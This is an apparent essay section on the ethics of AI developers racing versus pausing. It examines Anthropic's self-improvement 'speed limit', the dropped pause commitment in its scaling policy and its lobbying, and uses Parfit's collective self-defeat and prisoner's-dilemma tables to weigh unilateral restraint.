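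Amodei calls his "speed limit" on AI improving itself a first small step and an experiment, and says the wait could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, 2026). He announced it along with a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected the two measures to cost them much.

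The share offering makes bigger sacrifices harder. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that while Amodei was calling for a slowdown, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. The prospectus also warned of catastrophic risks to humanity, but this is weak evidence of how the company will act, since American companies must tell investors about serious risks. Investors who paid for a share of that market will lose money if Anthropic stops for long, and as a public benefit corporation it has to balance their interests against its mission.

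### The commitment Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. Until February 2026, the policy committed the company to slowing down or stopping, whatever its competitors did, if it could not give enough assurance that the risk was low. The third version dropped this commitment.

Amodei told Calvin that the company needed flexibility. *Anthropic has solved alignment*, a critical LessWrong post with a sarcastic title, paraphrases the reasoning more fully. According to this paraphrase, the original policy was supposed to lead competitors to make similar commitments, but they did not, and a company that pauses alone gets overtaken by others with no safety culture and can't save anyone if it fails.

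This reasoning is impartial, and it may be correct. If pausing alone would let a reckless developer take the lead, a company that cared equally about everybody would not want to be bound to pause. But a commitment to pause is valuable because the company makes it before it knows how much it would lose by keeping it. Without one, Anthropic will have to decide whether to pause at a time when it has the most to lose by pausing, and when its staff and investors most want to hear that the risk is acceptable.

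The change also shifts the burden of proof. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Suppose its researchers think the next model is probably safe but cannot show it. The old commitment would have required the company to slow down or stop, but Amodei's condition lets it carry on, because thinking a model is probably safe is not believing that safety is impossible. British safety law instead puts the burden on the company that wants to leave out a precaution, as in the *Edwards* case.

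### Trying to change the race

A developer that says it builds AI only because others will has a strong reason to stop the others. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (2026, posting as So8res) makes this a condition of building AI at all. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He says he has no confident view on whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one could do it more safely than competitors. But he is sure that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility "to do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*".

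This seems right. If a man tells the police he joined a gang only to moderate it, they will ask whether he ever tried to break it up.

Anthropic has done a good deal of this. Amodei says it argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed, when regulating AI was politically dangerous. In September he called for the whole industry to slow down, and he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, whether or not other companies did the same. In November he proposed a law with compulsory audits and a speed limit on self-improvement. He also asked that it leave states free to go further in most areas and not weaken companies' liability for the harm they cause.

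The bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress earlier in the autumn was much weaker. It would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Calvin thought it set an enormously high bar for the government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government. Cimino said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, in part because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. That may explain why the bill had no speed limit, but not why the company offered to override state laws. Its later position is better, although the difference became known only after a leak and a public row.

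Soares also criticizes how the company talks about the danger. In a television interview in September, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A year earlier he had put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. Telling the public plainly how large it thinks the danger is would help a company build support for a slowdown without reducing its technical lead. A company that wanted the race to end would therefore have little reason to be vague, though an upcoming share sale might give it several.

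Support for slowing everyone down is weaker evidence of impartiality when it comes from the leading company. Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning, and a limit that binds every company equally tends to keep the leader in front. Amodei says coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the proposal easier for companies to accept, but it also means a selfish leader could support it. Anthropic's support for a rule likely to end its lead would be stronger evidence.

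On this evidence, Anthropic has made sacrifices that are hard to explain if it cares only about profit, but it still mostly decides for itself when to make them. It may well be relying on the impartial argument to justify its existence and, perhaps without noticing, on a prerogative to justify staying ahead of its competitors.

### When every developer takes extra weight

By Nagel's reasoning, if Anthropic may give its own projects extra weight, so may its rivals. Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that when everyone favours their own, they can all end up with less of what they were trying to protect.

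Suppose two developers can each race or go slowly. A developer that races gains 10 units for its own projects, meaning those of its founders, staff and investors. The other developer loses 15 units, through lost business and a greater danger of disaster, and everyone else loses 20.

| | First developer's projects | Second developer's projects | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
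| Only the first races | +10 | −15 | −20 |
| Only the second races | −15 | +10 | −20 |
| Both race | −5 | −5 | −40 |

A developer gains 10 units by racing, whatever the other does. With an M of 5, its prerogative permits racing, because others lose 35 units, which is below the limit of 50. But if both developers use their prerogatives, each ends up 5 units worse off than if both had gone slowly, and the public loses 40.

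The result is no better if we judge it by each developer's own weighting. The first developer values its own racing at 5 × 10 − 35 = 15 units. When the second developer races, the first loses 15 units, which it counts as 75, the public loses 20, and the second gains 10, so the first counts a net loss of 85. If both race, each therefore judges the outcome to be 70 units worse than if neither had.

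This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, which people usually discuss as a problem for egoists. Parfit saw that it also arises in ordinary morality, because ordinary morality gives different people different aims. His main examples concern parents. Suppose that two parents, who cannot communicate, can each protect either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a greater one. If both put their own child first, as most people think they should, both children suffer the greater harm. Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person are achieved less well than if nobody had.

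Parfit did not think this refutes egoism. Egoism is a theory about what is rational for each person, and it does not imply that things will go well if everyone acts on it. But morality is supposed to be something a community can share, so Parfit argues that a moral theory needs revision if it fails in its own terms when everyone follows it. In his revised version of common-sense morality, people in such a situation should ideally all do whatever would best achieve everyone's aims, which means giving no priority to their own. In practice, each person ought to do so if she believes that enough others will. On this view, both developers ought to go slowly.

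A defender of prerogatives can reply that parents have a duty to favour their children, whereas a prerogative only permits a developer to favour itself. Because Scheffler's theory doesn't require anyone to race, it is less clearly self-defeating, but it still implies that neither developer has done anything wrong when they end up in the bottom row of the table. It seems reasonable that the permission lapses once a developer has good reason to think that enough others will also hold back.

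The number of developers that must slow down for them to do better than in a general race depends on the case. Suppose there are five developers, and each one that races sets its rivals back by 15 units in total, split evenly at 3.75 each. If all five race, each ends up 5 units worse off. If four slow down and one races, the four lose only 3.75 each, which is better than a general race. If only three slow down, they lose 7.5 each, which is worse. A developer that expected only two others to join it could therefore complain that restraint would leave it worse off than a general race. The public would still gain 20 units from each developer that slowed down, including the first.

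### If one developer stops

In the two-developer table, even if the second developer is certain to race, the first one's decision to go slowly spares the public 20 units and the second developer 15. Developers often reply that restraint by one of them changes nothing, but that is true only if something cancels out these gains, for example if another company steps in and creates the same danger. This is the replaceability argument again, and how much of the gain would be cancelled is a question of fact.

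Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether racing is even in the racer's interest. They write mainly about countries and set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side races, each gets 3 units, and if both do, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. They accept for the sake of argument that whoever controls the first AGI could dominate everyone else. But they argue that racing increases several risks that the winner would face too, including losing control of the AI and a war started by a rival afraid of losing.

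They warn against placing much weight on the exact numbers, but a small change shows what is at stake. Suppose that these dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. Racing is still better against an opponent who races, since it gets 2 rather than nothing. Against an opponent who holds back, however, holding back is now better, because 3 is more than 2.5. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, it is best to hold back when

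3p > 2.5p + 2(1 − p),

which means when p is above 80%. Each side may then be racing only because it expects the other to.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that racing may be warranted if the opponent is certain to race. They find that certainty implausible, and add that one side can influence the other through deterrence and cooperation. A company has fewer such tools than a government. It can't sign a treaty, and Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. But it can publish its safety evidence, let outsiders check that it has slowed down, and say what it would do if others did the same.

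Anthropic can't easily deny that it has influence of this kind, because the race to the top depends on it. If rivals copy its good practices, they might also copy its restraint. The best answer is that rivals imitate practices that require little sacrifice or attract recruits, and that slowing down is not one of them. This answer has some support, since competitors did not adopt the same commitments as Anthropic's scaling policy. But Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and OpenAI did pause some of its training that summer and autumn. Neither shows that a rival would follow Anthropic into a long halt, but p is clearly not zero.

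The dispute has also divided people who want AI development to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, discusses the demand that companies "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but objects to campaigns that focus on getting individual companies to stop. Mowshowitz disagrees, though he thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look. A company that closed quietly might change very little, but a leading developer that stopped and told the world the work was too dangerous to continue would give governments and rival companies new evidence about the danger.

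Parfit also discussed political solutions, which change the situation so that people no longer gain by favouring their own. In the two-developer table, a penalty of 11 units for racing would leave each developer 1 unit worse off racing than not racing, whatever the other did. The legal speed limit Amodei wants would work this way. It would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, so none would lose its place by waiting.

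This partly explains why Anthropic is waiting only 14 days by itself. On Parfit's revised view, a developer may hold back less when it expects to be alone than when others are bound to do the same. But Parfit's revision concerns what developers owe when each has its own aims to protect, and Anthropic says its aim is to reduce the risk to everyone. A company with that aim would base the length of its wait on how much each extra day reduces the danger, after allowing for what its rivals would do in the meantime. Anthropic could publish that calculation and let its outside evaluators check it.
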